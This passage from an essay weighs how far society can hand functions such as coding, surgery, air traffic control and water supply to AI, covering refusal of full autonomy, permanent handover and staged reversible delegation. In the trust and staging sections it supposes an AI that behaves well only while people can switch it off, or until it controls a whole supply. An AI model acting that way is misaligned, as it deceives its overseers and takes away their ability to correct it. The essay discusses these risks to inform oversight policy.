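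It is also unclear how much people's influence depends on governments needing them. Pensioners do little paid work, but politicians court them because they vote. Norway's government has a large income from oil, so it depends less on taxing ordinary wages, and the country has remained a democracy. However, Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and its government still needs people to staff its hospitals and army. These examples suggest that good institutions can survive when a government needs its people less, but they can't show what would happen if nobody needed people's work at all.

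AI companies are also handing some of their own work to AI. As Bodkin and colleagues note, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75 per cent of their new code. Managers at these companies presumably approved this, but the public had no say in it.

Writing code is a large part of AI research. That research is an unusual function to hand over because whoever does it helps determine what later AI systems can do and what they aim at. If people lost track of it, they could lose some of their ability to judge how every other function is allocated.

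### Refusing, delegating in steps, and handing over

One response is to refuse some kinds of delegation altogether. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues argue that the risks to people grow as they give an AI system more control. They rank systems by how much the AI decides, from programs whose output has no effect on what happens next to agents that can write and run their own code without limits set by people. They think developers should not build the last kind. One of their examples is from 1980, when American computers falsely reported that about 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way, and people found the error by checking other warning systems.

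That example supports having a human check an unreliable machine, but not the claim that more human control always means less risk. A supervisor who often overrules a better system can add more errors than she removes. Mitchell and colleagues are right, though, that some mistakes leave no chance to try again. Their proposal may also lead to fewer deaths than it seems to. An AI surgeon doesn't need the freedom to write new software and run it anywhere, so a hospital could save its 400 patients without a fully autonomous agent. The loss would be greater wherever such an agent could do something valuable that a restricted one couldn't, such as finding a cure nobody knew how to look for.

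At the other extreme, people could hand a function over for good once the AI had earned their trust. This would save the cost of trained engineers and manual valves, and it makes sense when the chance of a bad system is low enough. But a good record is mainly evidence of how the AI behaves under similar conditions. Abbass treats the danger in trusting anyone as depending on their capability, their intent and their opportunity to do harm. A clerk who never steals from a till with $50 in it may behave differently when he has the keys to the vault. An AI that has directed aircraft perfectly for twenty years, under people who could switch it off, hasn't shown what it would do if they couldn't, or that it would choose good safety goals.

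Delegating in reversible steps avoids some of the drawbacks of both delegating everything at once and delegating nothing. A city could let the AI run one reservoir, then a district, and then the whole supply, waiting at each stage for as long as a fault would probably take to appear. People get many of the benefits early, and they learn about the AI before they depend on it completely. However, people the AI would have saved die during the waits, and the stages don't protect against an AI that deliberately behaves well until it controls the whole supply.

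The steps also have to remain reversible for the country as a whole. Each of the 100 hospitals could follow this policy carefully and the country could still run out of surgeons. A government that wanted to be able to return to human surgeons would have to count surgeons nationwide and pay some hospitals to keep theirs. It would have to do this before the last medical school closed, while the AI was working well and the spending looked wasteful.
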